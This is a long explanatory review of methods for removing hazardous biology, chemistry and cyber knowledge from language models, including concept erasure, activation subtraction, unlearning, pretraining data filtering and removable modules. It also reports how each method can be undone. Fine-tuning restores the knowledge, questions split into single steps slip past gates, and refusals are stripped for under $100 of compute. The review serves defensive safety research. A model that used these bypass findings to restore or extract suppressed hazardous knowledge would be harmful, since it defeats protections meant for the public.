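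This guarantee covers only linear readers. Suppose hazardous texts produce values of −1 and +1 equally often along some direction, while harmless texts always produce zero. Both averages are zero, so a linear reader cannot distinguish the groups, but squaring the values separates them perfectly. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives an example in which a curved boundary still separates two groups after LEACE. *Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) describes a method meant to remove such nonlinear information. The concept became steadily harder to recover as the method kept fewer dimensions, so stronger protection leaves fewer dimensions for other information.

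Language models are nonlinear, so a later layer might use information that a linear classifier can't detect. *LEACE* argues that this may matter less than it seems, because networks appear to encode many features linearly. But the method's guarantee applies only to the activations it edits, and later layers could make any remaining nonlinear trace linearly detectable again. The paper therefore also describes "concept scrubbing", which erases the concept at every layer in turn. The experiments on language models removed information about gender and about grammatical categories such as noun and verb.

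The proof also does not cover retraining. Fine-tuning changes how the model computes its activations, so an edit calculated for the old activations may not fit the new ones. RMU has no such proof, but it illustrates the risk. Linear probes did little better than chance on its activations, but Li and colleagues, who designed RMU for closed models, found that fine-tuning an RMU model on the cybersecurity forget set restored its WMDP score.

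A bigger problem for hazardous knowledge is that the guarantee applies only to a label. Perfectly erasing the label "clock repair" stops a linear reader from telling whether a text is about clock repair, but the model may still be able to work out what to do when the mainspring sticks. To cover the whole procedure, a developer would need to label every piece of information in it, and stopping a reader from recovering each label still wouldn't cover what the model can infer by combining the pieces.

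He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, prove that linear erasure also faces a trade-off when useful information is associated with sensitive information. They studied chest X-rays. A hospital might want to share information about collapsed lungs without revealing which patients had chest tubes, but patients with collapsed lungs are more likely to have tubes. An eraser that removes all linear information about tubes must therefore either destroy the linear signal for collapsed lungs or leave tubes detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. In their experiments, tubes remained detectable within each diagnosis.

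Their proof assumes two yes-or-no labels, and their experiments used image models. But hazardous and legitimate biology are similarly associated, since people who ask about dangerous pathogens are often doing ordinary research. He and colleagues propose removing from the activations only the information about the sensitive label that the useful label does not already provide. Applying this to biology would require deciding which knowledge legitimate work needs before erasing the rest.

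### Control vectors and misleading success

A control vector is a direction that a developer adds to or subtracts from a model's activations to change the model's behaviour. The first version of Li and colleagues' unlearning method, called CuT, used control vectors to steer the model's activations on hazardous texts towards those of a novice. Further tests showed that CuT worked because it made the activations larger, and that a random direction did just as well, which is why RMU uses one.

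Dang and colleagues found another misleading sign of successful unlearning. They trained Zephyr-7B to remove a direction associated with truthfulness from its activations on the WMDP forget sets. Its accuracy on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions fell from 54.4% to 32.9%, although nobody had identified that direction as hazardous knowledge. Removing a random direction lowered the accuracy only to 50.2%. Removing the truthfulness direction also lowered the model's MMLU score from 58.4% to 52.0% and its accuracy on one test of truthfulness from 39.0% to 26.1%.

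A low WMDP score after subtraction is poor evidence that the direction contained the hazardous knowledge. The model may use the direction for something more general, such as telling true statements from false ones, and be unable to answer the questions without it. A better experiment would also remove other meaningful directions of similar importance and check that this lowers the score less. Removing random directions is too weak a test, because in a space with thousands of dimensions a random direction is nearly at right angles to almost everything the model uses.

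### Subtraction that leaves the weights alone

*Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, published in May 2026, describes a more selective way to subtract at run time. The method has five steps:

1. It sorts the forget set into clusters of similar texts and records the model's average activation for each cluster.
2. A separate small model compares each incoming question with the clusters. If none is similar enough, the main model answers normally.
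3. If one or more clusters match, the method averages their recorded activations and removes the part that points in the same direction as the average for the retain set.
4. It subtracts a fraction of the result from the activation at one layer.
5. It restores the activation to its original length, because changes in length can disrupt later layers.

The second step matters most for preserving the model's other abilities. When the researchers applied a single direction to every question, the usefulness score of their smallest Llama model fell to zero. With the gate, the method lowered Zephyr-7B's accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions from 43.10% to 26.47%. It slightly outperformed RMU on both that test and MMLU, and required no training. On other models, preparing the directions took between 1.3 and 10.6 minutes on one graphics processor.

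The gate is also a weak point, because the model answers normally whenever the gate misses a question. In tests with questions about fictional authors, the gate detected 86% of the questions it should have caught, and common adversarial prompts lowered this to 74%. Asking about one step of a procedure at a time might evade the gate even more often, since a question about which oil suits a small pivot may not resemble a clock repair manual.

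The method protects only models that a company hosts. The paper acknowledges that the knowledge stays in the weights, and that anyone who has the weights or removes the stored directions gets the original model back. The method therefore has no durability against someone who holds the weights. When a developer releases the weights, the paper recommends using the method as a complement to permanent removal. The method also assumes that the subject is roughly linear and that the small model can separate it from harmless subjects.

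### Subtracting what is common

In *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, Sondej and Yang (2025) subtract directions from the training update instead of from the model's activations. They subtract the directions that harmless and hazardous texts share, so the rest of the update should affect only the hazardous facts.

Sondej and Yang calculated the update that would make a model forget that Paris is the capital of France, and found that it acted 84% as strongly on the fact that Madrid is the capital of Spain. Most of the update affected things the two sentences share, such as the idea of a capital. They think this is why fine-tuning so easily reverses unlearning. An attacker's texts also involve these shared ideas, so training on those texts repairs the damage and the hazardous facts return.

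An update to a weight matrix is the product of two things: the activations entering it and the gradients, which show how its outputs should change. CIR finds the average of each and the directions in which each varies most, then removes them with the same formula as in the toy example. For activations, this gives

a_pure = a′ − [(a′·p₁)p₁ + (a′·p₂)p₂ + … + (a′·p₂₄)p₂₄]

where a′ is the activation after removing the average direction, and p₁ to p₂₄ are the 24 most common directions of variation. CIR removes 36 such directions from the gradients. It then multiplies the two cleaned results to get the update.

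Sondej and Yang tested CIR on Llama-3.1-8B using a version of Deeb and Roger's design. They fine-tuned the model on 80% of the unlearned facts for 100 epochs and tested it on the rest. They stopped CIR once the model's loss on ordinary text had risen by 0.1%, but allowed a 3% rise for the competing methods. After fine-tuning, CIR had still reduced accuracy 80 times as much as the best competing method in biology and 30 times as much in cybersecurity.

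These ratios are less impressive than they sound. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so a rival method that did 80 times worse in biology lowered it by at most 1.25 points. The comparison mainly confirms that the effects of the older methods barely lasted. It also rests on only a few dozen questions per subject, because the researchers kept a fifth of a small set for the final test. But they used facts that the model had learned in pretraining and fine-tuned it for a long time, so this is some of the better evidence that a change to the weights can last.

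In 50 other runs, fine-tuning mostly reversed only the unlearning that happened after general performance had begun to decline. If this holds more widely, developers could stop unlearning when the loss on ordinary text rises slightly. Much of the extra forgetting from harsher methods would also be temporary.

CIR is less promising for procedures. Sondej and Yang started from a question set that already excluded questions testing skills, and they kept only questions with answers shorter than 60 characters. Their forget set paraphrased each fact in three short sentences. They caution that protecting a whole subject would require unlearning orders of magnitude more facts, and that existing collections of hazardous text contain mostly harmless material. Forgetting may also fail to carry over between languages. In a small test, the update for the fact about Paris acted 54% as strongly on the German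 version of the sentence but only 4% as strongly on the Portuguese version.

CIR relies on the assumption that common representations are irrelevant to the hazard. Sondej and Yang say this works for knowledge but not for general tendencies such as deceptiveness, and it probably also fails for many of the abilities needed to make a procedure work. Noticing that a result looks wrong, finding the likely cause and trying again are common in harmless texts, so CIR would tend to filter these abilities out of the update and leave them in the model.

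### A permanent edit to a weight matrix

*Orthogonal Boundary Unlearning for Dual-Use Concepts in Large Language Models* (Ronchetti, October 2026) builds the subtraction into the weights. For a single direction v, removing v from an activation h before multiplying by a matrix W gives the same output as replacing W with W − (Wv)vᵀ, where vᵀ is v written as a row. The edited matrix performs the subtraction every time, so a user can't leave it out.

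Ronchetti subtracts a whole subspace and protects another. He runs hazardous and harmless texts from the same field through the model and finds the main directions for each. The edited matrix is

W′ = W − W·P_f·P⊥

When the matrix receives an activation, P⊥ first discards the part that lies in the harmless subspace. P_f then keeps the part of the remainder in the hazardous subspace, and the edit subtracts only that. An activation entirely in the harmless subspace passes through unchanged.

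The toy example shows the price of this protection. Suppose the harmless subspace is the direction (1, 0), and the hazardous direction is again (0.6, 0.8). The harmless activation (1, 0) is now safe. For the hazardous activation (2, 1), the part outside the harmless subspace is (0, 1), which has a dot product of 0.8 with the hazardous direction. The edit therefore gives

(2, 1) − 0.8 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.52, 0.36)

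This still has a dot product of 1.2 with the hazardous direction, down from 2 before the edit, so protecting the harmless activation has left 60% of the hazardous component in place.

Ronchetti also tested a trained version, which uses gradient ascent on hazardous text but allows changes only outside the harmless subspace. The table gives results for four small open-weight models. The multiple-choice figures are accuracy on WMDP's cybersecurity questions, and compliance is the share of hazardous open-ended requests that the model answered instead of refusing.

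| Model and measure | Original | Calculated edit | Trained version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, multiple choice | 49.3% | 48.2% | 48.0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, compliance | 22.5% | 22.2% | 3.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B, multiple choice | 41.1% | 39.1% | 40.6% |
| Gemma-3-4B, compliance | 30.6% | 40.9% | 23.3% |
| SmolLM3-3B, multiple choice | 42.7% | 41.6% | 42.1% |
| SmolLM3-3B, compliance | 98.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% |
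| Granite-4.2-3B, multiple choice | 38.4% | 31.5% | 28.1% |
| Granite-4.2-3B, compliance | 78.0% | 73.2% | 66.9% |

Multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed on three of the models. It fell substantially only on Granite, where the MMLU score also fell, from 52.4% to 41.1% with the calculated edit and to 32.3% with the trained version. The guarantee for harmless activations evidently didn't protect the model as a whole. The guarantee is exact only for activations inside the harmless subspace. Ronchetti estimated that subspace from a limited set of questions, and it covered 95% of their variation.

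The trained version reduced compliance much more than multiple-choice accuracy, most clearly on Qwen. It had no such effect on SmolLM, which almost never refused before training. Ronchetti suggests that making technical answers less likely leads a model to fall back on refusals it has already learned. He concludes that the method mostly makes the model refuse and does not erase the facts. The calculated edit, a purer case of subtraction, barely reduced compliance on Qwen and increased it on Gemma.

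The evidence is thin for Ronchetti's claim that the method's resistance to relearning is durable. He fine-tuned the edited Qwen models for 100 steps on cybersecurity texts and counted the steps until they regained half of the lost multiple-choice accuracy. A version trained without protecting the harmless subspace took 30 steps, while neither of the protected versions regained half within the 100 steps. But those two had lost only 20 to 24 correct answers out of 1,987, so they had very little to recover. He acknowledges the narrow margin and recommends longer tests that retrain all of the weights. He also didn't compare the method with RMU or other established methods, or test models larger than 4 billion parameters.

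### Could one direction hold a procedure?

Subtracting one direction v from a model's activations removes one number, h·v, from each activation h. That number could encode that a text is about clock repair, or that the model should refuse, but not the whole repair procedure. The procedure includes the order of the steps, the reason for each and the signs that something has gone wrong. The number could take a different value at each word of the procedure, but the model would still need other directions to represent what those values mean and to choose the next action.

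If a model uses a single direction as a general signal to recall everything it knows about clock repair, subtracting that direction could still make the whole procedure hard to reach. But the steps would remain in the weights, and fine-tuning or a question that bypasses the signal might bring them back. The subtraction would therefore suppress the knowledge rather than remove it, even if the model failed every question.

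A subspace with many directions could hold more, but it would also overlap more with harmless work. In Ronchetti's four models, capturing 95% of the variation in activations took 4.0% of the available dimensions for ten harmless questions from dual-use fields and 26.6% for 500. That variation reflects grammar and general vocabulary as well as technical knowledge, so these figures don't measure the size of a subject, but they suggest that a varied body of text occupies hundreds of directions.

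Subtraction is also difficult because the direction that best identifies toxic text varies between layers. *Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* compares these directions in Llama-3.1-8B and finds that most pairs have a cosine below 0.5, so they are more than 60 degrees apart. If two directions have a cosine of 0.5, removing one from an activation that points along the other leaves 75% of the activation's component along that other direction, since 1 − 0.5² = 0.75. The study therefore targets a separate direction at each of several layers. This reduced toxicity by 6% to 24%, compared with 2% to 3% for an approach like RMU.

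Toxicity is only an analogy for procedural knowledge. The same study argues that models represent toxicity and factual knowledge differently, and it didn't measure the direction for any procedure. But if the direction for even a fairly simple property of text changes from layer to layer, a developer has little reason to expect a procedure to have the same direction throughout the model.

The ability to correct mistakes may be the hardest part to subtract. A clock restorer who listens for an uneven tick, guesses the cause and tests the guess reasons much like a mechanic with a noisy engine. If a model represents that reasoning similarly for both tasks, the directions involved will overlap heavily, and an edit strong enough to impair the model's ability to repair clocks will probably impair its ability to repair engines too.

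## Keeping knowledge out during pretraining

Unlearning and subtraction both start from a model in which hazardous knowledge is already mixed with other knowledge. A developer can avoid this problem by removing hazardous texts from the pretraining data. Because the resulting model was never trained on those texts, it is the natural baseline for evaluating methods that remove knowledge after training.

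The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) ranks filtering among the most durable defences available for open-weight models. Filtering is also hard to revise, since a developer who finds a mistake in the filter has to retrain the model.

### A filter in two stages

The main evidence comes from *Deep Ignorance*, in which O'Brien and colleagues tried to keep a model from learning the biology behind WMDP's questions. Pretraining datasets contain hundreds of millions of documents, too many to examine closely, so they began with a cheap test:

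1. **Keywords.** A language model compiled a list of key terms from the 24,453 papers in WMDP's biology forget set. A program then searched every training document for these terms and passed those with fewer than two, which were about 91% of the total.
2. **Classifier.** A small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, judged the remaining 9% and sent the harmless ones back into the training data.

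The second stage exists because words such as "pathogen" also appear in farming advice and hospital leaflets. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the compute used to train the model.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens of text. The last phase of training covered 50 billion of those tokens and had a larger share of scientific and instructional material. Their "strong" filter used only the keywords, and removed 8.42% of documents from the main phase and 9.36% from the last. Their "weak" filter was identical in the main phase but added the classifier in the last, where it removed 4.96%. Many of the documents removed in the main phase were harmless.

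Despite this broad cut, the filtered models scored about as well as the unfiltered one on general knowledge and common sense. They scored no better than chance on the fill-in version of WMDP's biology questions, which prevents models from comparing the options. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that removing so much text could have effects that standard tests miss.

### How long the ignorance lasted

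O'Brien and colleagues next fine-tuned the models on text about dual-use biology for up to 10,000 steps, or about 305 million tokens. This was more fine-tuning than any earlier study they reviewed had used to test a language model of this kind. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much fine-tuning as models protected after training.

Fine-tuning on harmless encyclopaedia text is a better test of whether knowledge is absent from a model. It quickly undid circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's processing of harmful text, but did not change the filtered models' biology scores, because those models had no suppressed knowledge to recover.

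The filtered models were less resistant when the researchers altered their activations directly. This raised their multiple-choice scores surprisingly far, but not their fill-in scores, so it may have improved the models' test-taking more than their knowledge of biology.

Besides filtering, O'Brien and colleagues tried teaching the models false biology by adding documents that contained it to the last phase of training. This gave no convincing improvement over filtering alone and often raised the filtered models' scores. They suspect that text merely sounding like biology helped the models guess.

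### Information supplied in the prompt

A model pretrained on filtered data can still use information given in its prompt. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with 1,000 questions that another language model wrote from the abstracts of biology papers. Each question was meant to be hard for a non-expert without the abstract and easy with it. The filtered models answered well when the prompt included the abstract.

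A user could therefore restore the filtered knowledge by supplying documents or connecting the model to a search engine. O'Brien and colleagues point out that anyone who can find the right document could also read it without a model, which limits the extra danger. This argument is weaker for procedures, because someone with ten papers that each cover part of a task may still need help ordering the parts, adapting them and working out what went wrong.

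Circuit breaking fails in different cases from filtering, so the two work well together. Models with circuit breaking answered poorly even when the prompt included the abstract, because the method disrupts their processing of such text wherever it comes from. Adding it to a filtered model also improved resistance to prompts containing worked examples and to altered activations. But every defence, including the combination, failed when the researchers both fine-tuned the models and supplied the abstract. Fine-tuning presumably undid the circuit breaking, so the models could use the information in the prompt.

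This weakness can be an advantage for a company that hosts its model. The company could give vetted biologists access to a library of sensitive documents and withhold it from everyone else.

### A large gain at a small price

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100 in computing. One fine-tuning run of 10,000 steps takes roughly ten hours on a single high-end processor and costs about $50.

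The estimate assumes that recovery takes 10,000 steps, but O'Brien and colleagues report that their models resisted that many, so full recovery could cost more. Even ten times the estimate, $500, would not stop a serious adversary.

A defence can last far longer than the alternatives and still be cheap to defeat. If an ordinary unlearning method fails after 300 steps, defeating it costs $1.50 at a price of $50 per 10,000 steps. Filtering lasts 33 times as long, but defeating it costs the adversary less than $50 more.

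The attack needs little training because the adversary doesn't have to build a model from scratch. Pretraining has already given the filtered model English, ordinary biology and the ability to learn from technical text. The 305 million tokens of fine-tuning are about 1/1,800 of the tokens it processed in pretraining. Even removing a subject completely would leave these advantages in place.

Larger models cost more to fine-tune. The computing required is roughly proportional to

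number of parameters × number of tokens

so the same text would cost about $5,000 to train into a model with 100 times as many parameters. That is a rough guide, because a larger model might need more text to recover, or less.

Both groups of researchers note that the computing bill excludes the cost of finding suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think this could be the real obstacle, and cite WMDP, which cost more than $200,000 to build. But that sum also paid for expert-written test questions, which an adversary doesn't need, and once someone has collected the text, others can copy it. For a procedure, however, the most useful text would explain how to recognise and correct failures, and published papers often omit this. Nobody has measured how much that omission raises the cost.

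### Finer filters and active suppression

Filtering whole documents removes harmless sentences along with hazardous ones, and misses hazardous sentences in documents about something else. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Their filter might, for example, remove two sentences on an outbreak of disease from a news report about a war and keep the rest.

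The experiments used models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, a model trained with token filtering predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Token filtering also harmed biology performance less than document filtering did for the same reduction in medical performance.

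Token filtering also made the models easier to control. After training to refuse medical questions, token-filtered models refused them twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing many ordinary requests. This should reassure developers who worry that a model can't learn to decline a subject it knows nothing about. Rathi and Radford suggest that the model only has to notice that the words are unfamiliar.

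The retraining results are less favourable to document filters than those in *Deep Ignorance*. To match the unfiltered model on medical text, a model trained with token filtering needed 13 times as much fine-tuning text as one treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles representations. A model trained with document filtering needed only 1.5 times as much as the RMU model.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) tested a way to strengthen document filtering. They removed medical documents from the training text, then took one step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents after every 50 ordinary training steps. These extra steps make the model worse at predicting medical text while it is still learning everything else. The table shows how many million tokens of medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

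| Parameters | Document filtering | Document filtering, then RMU | Token filtering | Document filtering with suppression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 2.09 |

At the largest size, recovering the knowledge took 20 times as much text after suppression as after document filtering alone, with little loss of general ability. A model can therefore be harder to teach than one that was never trained on the subject, so the filtered model is a reference point for judging removal but not an upper limit on durability.

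This is also a clear case of a large relative gain with a small absolute cost. At the prices Maiwald and colleagues use, the computing for 2.09 million tokens on a model of this size costs less than ten cents.

In Glarou and Jaggi's study, document filtering failed after 100,000 tokens, while O'Brien and colleagues' models resisted about 3,000 times as many. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical papers, which depends partly on vocabulary and style that it can pick up quickly, whereas O'Brien and colleagues asked questions about particular facts. The studies also used models of different sizes and filters that removed different material. On medical test questions, suppression stayed ahead of document filtering throughout Glarou and Jaggi's longest runs, but by the end it did no better than token filtering.

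### Filtering in protein models

In October 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute and several partners, including the University of Oxford, tested filtering on protein language models. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string of letters. A protein language model learns to fill in hidden letters in these strings, and what it learns helps predict how a mutation will change a protein.

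Maiwald and colleagues trained models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters on data with and without viral proteins. The broadest filter also removed other proteins that closely resemble viral ones. Filtering made the models worse at filling in viral proteins but hardly affected their performance on other proteins.

Filtering had a larger effect on the larger model. On a test of ranking mutations by their effects, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is no better than chance, filtering lowered the score for viral proteins by 0.07 at 650 million parameters and by 0.12 at 3 billion. The filtered models improved with size, but less than the unfiltered ones.

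Maiwald and colleagues then fine-tuned the filtered models on the removed proteins until the models matched unfiltered ones of the same size. At 3 billion parameters, restoring the ability to fill in viral proteins cost between $47 and $79 in computing. At 650 million it cost roughly $15, and at the two smallest sizes less than 15 cents. The researchers conclude that filtering is moderately effective but not durable against someone with modest computing resources and the relevant data. Because the cost rose with model size, filtering could be a better obstacle in much larger models, but this extrapolates from one family of models, with a single training run for each size and filter.

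Protein models differ from text models in ways that matter for both the filter and the adversary:

- Databases label each protein with the organism it comes from, so a developer can define the filter precisely. No such label marks a paragraph about a hazardous technique.
- The same public databases supply the data for undoing the filter, so the missing data is a weaker obstacle than it may be for text.
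- A protein model predicts properties of sequences. It can't explain a laboratory procedure or help somebody whose experiment has failed.

The result is therefore weak evidence about procedural knowledge in text models, but it still matters for biological risk. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* reports that 1.4% of biological AI models other than large language models have any safeguards, compared with 95% of leading language models. Filtering the training data is one of the more common safeguards among the few biological models that have them.

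### Modules that a developer can remove

Filtering produces a single model, so a developer who wants to give virologists a more knowledgeable version has to train a second one. Removable modules are intended to provide both versions from one training run by confining the hazardous knowledge to parameters that the developer can delete.

The technique behind them is gradient routing. A gradient is the signal that determines how training changes each weight. *Gradient routing* describes selectively blocking gradients so that particular data changes only particular parts of the network. If clock repair manuals change only one part of a model, deleting that part should remove most of what the model learned from the manuals.

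Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, developed this into a method called GRAM, in work by the company AE Studio with Anthropic. They add a few small modules to each layer of the model, one for each sensitive subject. The output of the enlarged part of the layer is

output = core(h) + m₁ × module₁(h) + m₂ × module₂(h) + …

where h is the incoming activation and each m is 1 if the module is switched on and 0 if it is off. Training follows three rules:

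1. On ordinary text, the core and the other shared weights learn as usual. Now and then a random module is switched on too, so that the model works well with or without it.
2. On virology text, the core and the virology module make the prediction together, and the module always learns from it.
3. The shared weights learn from only some of the virology text. The less they learn from, the better the isolation, but the worse the model becomes at virology with the module on.

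After training, the developer can delete the virology module or leave it in for approved users. Four modules give 16 possible combinations.

The main experiment trained a model with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general text and about 40 million tokens on each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Deleting a module lowered performance on its subject about as much as filtering did, while general performance stayed close to that of an ordinary model.

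Roland and colleagues also retrained the models on about 0.5 million tokens for each removed subject. GRAM resisted retraining about as well as filtering did, while an unlearning method applied after training lost most of its effect. The test was mild, using about 1/600 as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used. Roland and colleagues expect that an adversary with more resources could recover some of the ability even from a filtered model.

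GRAM has a clearer advantage over filtering when labels are missing. The researchers removed the labels from half the training data, so that a filter would let the unlabelled virology through as ordinary text. They measured the remaining virology knowledge with a compute ratio, the share of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same performance, so a lower ratio means that less knowledge remains. The ratio was 0.85 with filtering and 0.60 with GRAM. Once the virology module has begun to specialise, it seems to absorb much of the unlabelled virology. But the researchers removed labels at random, while a real classifier is likely to miss particular kinds of document, such as those with unusual wording.

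With both GRAM and filtering, performance on the removed subjects fell further behind an ordinary model's as model size increased from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. Roland and colleagues note, however, that the larger models were still better at those subjects than the smaller ones in absolute terms. Absolute performance is more relevant to misuse, because somebody planning an attack cares about how much help the model can give.

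A developer would delete the modules before releasing an open-weight model and could keep the full version for trusted users. A simpler alternative, which did nearly as well in the main experiment, is to train a model on filtered text and then add small sets of extra weights for the sensitive subjects. Publishing that model without the extra weights is the same as publishing a filtered one.

Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* calls the GRAM results preliminary. None of the company's production models uses the method, and the company isn't sure any will. Roland and colleagues measured only how well the models predict text, and they don't know whether later training, such as teaching a model to follow instructions, would weaken the separation.

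### Can a topic filter stop a procedure?

Suppose a developer removes every document about clock repair from the pretraining data. The model will not learn which way a particular maker's screws turn, because nothing else in the data implies it. But it could work out much of the repair procedure from general mechanics, just as a model that has undergone unlearning may be able to reconstruct a missing step.

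O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents but works poorly for general tendencies such as toxicity. Only part of a procedure is precise knowledge of this kind. A filter can remove the exact quantities and materials, but the ability to order steps, notice a failure and try something else comes from texts on every practical subject.

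Some invented numbers show how much this could matter. Take again a task of ten steps that each succeed 90% of the time, and suppose that filtering removes three of them. If the model or the user can reconstruct each missing step half the time, the whole task succeeds about 6% of the time instead of 35%:

0.9⁷ × 0.5³ ≈ 0.06

If the person notices every failure and can try each step a second time, the chance rises to about 39%, compared with 90% for the full procedure. A document that supplies the three missing steps would remove the difference. Filtering helps most when it removes several steps that are hard to guess and hard to find elsewhere, and when failures are hard to diagnose.

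Topic filters also have a technical weakness. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier looks for text about a subject, which is only an imperfect proxy for text that makes a model more capable in it. For example, GPT-2, an early language model, learned some basic French from scraps of French in English documents. Rathi and Radford suggest filtering text by its measured influence on an ability, and they warn that a much larger model might learn a dangerous ability from the few examples that get past the filter. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* notes that researchers haven't yet established which training content leads to which capabilities.

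The protein study offers limited evidence that permitted data can partly replace what a filter removed. When Maiwald and colleagues fine-tuned their largest filtered model only on measurements from non-viral proteins, it closed 63% of its original gap in predicting viral mutations on one benchmark and 33% on another. An unfiltered model given the same fine-tuning still performed better.

A developer could respond by filtering more broadly, but that would also remove legitimate science. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter tested at Anthropic that targeted information about weapons of mass destruction. It lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8% without a significant loss elsewhere. Since guessing scores 25%, the filter removed a third of the model's accuracy above chance, but the model knew little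 to begin with. It is still unclear how well a filter can separate harmful from useful science, and Anthropic warns that some dual-use abilities may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate them cleanly.

Better reasoning could weaken filters further. In an online discussion of the GRAM paper by Roland and colleagues, one reader asked whether the method would still be useful once models can work out the missing knowledge. The reply was that it would, because rebuilding a subject from supplied texts takes more compute and gives a company more to monitor. The monitoring argument holds for closed models, but an adversary who has the weights can run the model unmonitored and needs only the extra compute.

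No published study appears to have tested whether a model can guide someone through a whole task in a subject filtered out of its training data. The experiments described here used multiple-choice questions, short answers, or the prediction of text and proteins. Researchers could test for this ability safely by filtering a harmless craft out of the training data of a more capable model than those in *Deep Ignorance*, then asking it to plan a job in that craft and diagnose faults along the way.

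## What the evidence shows in biology, cybersecurity and chemistry

The methods described so far may work better in some fields than in others. Biological, chemical and cyber attacks all depend on multi-step procedures, but these require different mixes of facts, reasoning and practical skill. Most research on durability concerns biology, with less on cybersecurity and very little on chemistry.

### What a procedure demands

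A procedure can demand at least four things, and a model learns each from a different part of its training data.

| What a procedure demands | Where a model learns it | Likely cost of removing it |
|---|---|---|
| Specialist facts | A small share of documents | Small, unless harmless work uses the same facts |
| General reasoning | Almost all text | Severe, because every task needs it |
| Hands-on skill | Written descriptions, which capture only part of it | Small, but the user may already have the skill |
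| Coding ability | A large body of ordinary code | Large, because programmers use the same ability |

Attacks in biology and chemistry depend mainly on specialist facts and hands-on skill, and they require general reasoning when something fails. Cyber attacks need little hands-on skill but depend heavily on coding ability. A model that can run commands can also carry out a cyber attack itself, but it usually needs a person to do laboratory work.

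Specialist facts should be the easiest of the four to remove. They appear in few documents, so a developer has some chance of collecting those documents into a forget set, and little else in the model relies on them. Coding ability should be much harder to remove, because a model uses nearly the same ability to work out why a program crashes as to work out how an attacker could make it crash.

This argument has not been tested directly. A direct test would use one unlearning method to remove specialist facts and, separately, a coding skill, then compare how much other ability the model lost for the same amount of forgetting. The closest evidence is mixed. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that data filtering suits precise knowledge found in few documents, which supports the argument. But Roland and colleagues deleted modules for cybersecurity and for the programming language Lisp with little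 loss of general ability. They measured only how well the model predicted text, so their result doesn't show whether the model could still find a flaw in a program afterwards.

### Removing refusals in all three fields

Refusal training seems to be equally fragile whatever the subject. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, tested 11 open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters, before and after removing their refusals. They measured accuracy on WMDP, as a rough guide to what a model knows, and the rate at which it complied with openly harmful requests. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of how much dangerous help the model would provide:

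effective dangerous capability = WMDP accuracy × compliance rate

The safety gap is how much this number rises when someone removes the refusals. The table shows the smallest and largest Llama models before and after fine-tuning.

| Model and field | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Compliance before | Compliance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion, biology | 57% | 57% | 2% | 58% |
| 1 billion, chemistry | 40% | 40% | 3% | 55% |
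| 1 billion, cybersecurity | 36% | 35% | 3% | 60% |
| 405 billion, biology | 85% | 85% | 3% | 80% |
| 405 billion, chemistry | 73% | 74% | 6% | 86% |
| 405 billion, cybersecurity | 62% | 62% | 5% | 87% |

Accuracy hardly changed, so the refusals had hidden the models' knowledge without reducing it. In biology, the larger model's score rose from about 0.03 to 0.68 (0.85 × 0.80), and the smaller model's from 0.01 to 0.33. A developer who tested only the released versions would have judged the two models about equally safe.

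Dombrowski and colleagues conclude that the gap widens with model size, which is true across the whole range but not for every increase in size. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters had a slightly smaller gap in biology than one with 8 billion (0.49 against 0.53), because it complied with 18% of the requests before any tampering. The smallest Qwen model complied with 74% before tampering, so there were few refusals for tampering to remove.

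The score is rough. A model with no relevant knowledge that answered every request would still get about 0.25 by guessing a quarter of the multiple-choice answers correctly. After correcting for blind guessing, the smallest Llama model's chemistry accuracy is about 20%, not 40%, and the largest's is about 64%. The correction works less well in biology, where the questions are easier to guess, so the table doesn't show that models have more knowledge of biology than of chemistry. A response can also count as compliant even if it is wrong. The harmful requests differ from the WMDP questions, and Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their measure may overestimate the danger if models are worse at answering the harmful requests. They didn't test models with tamper-resistant defences.

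### Biology: 153 novices in a laboratory

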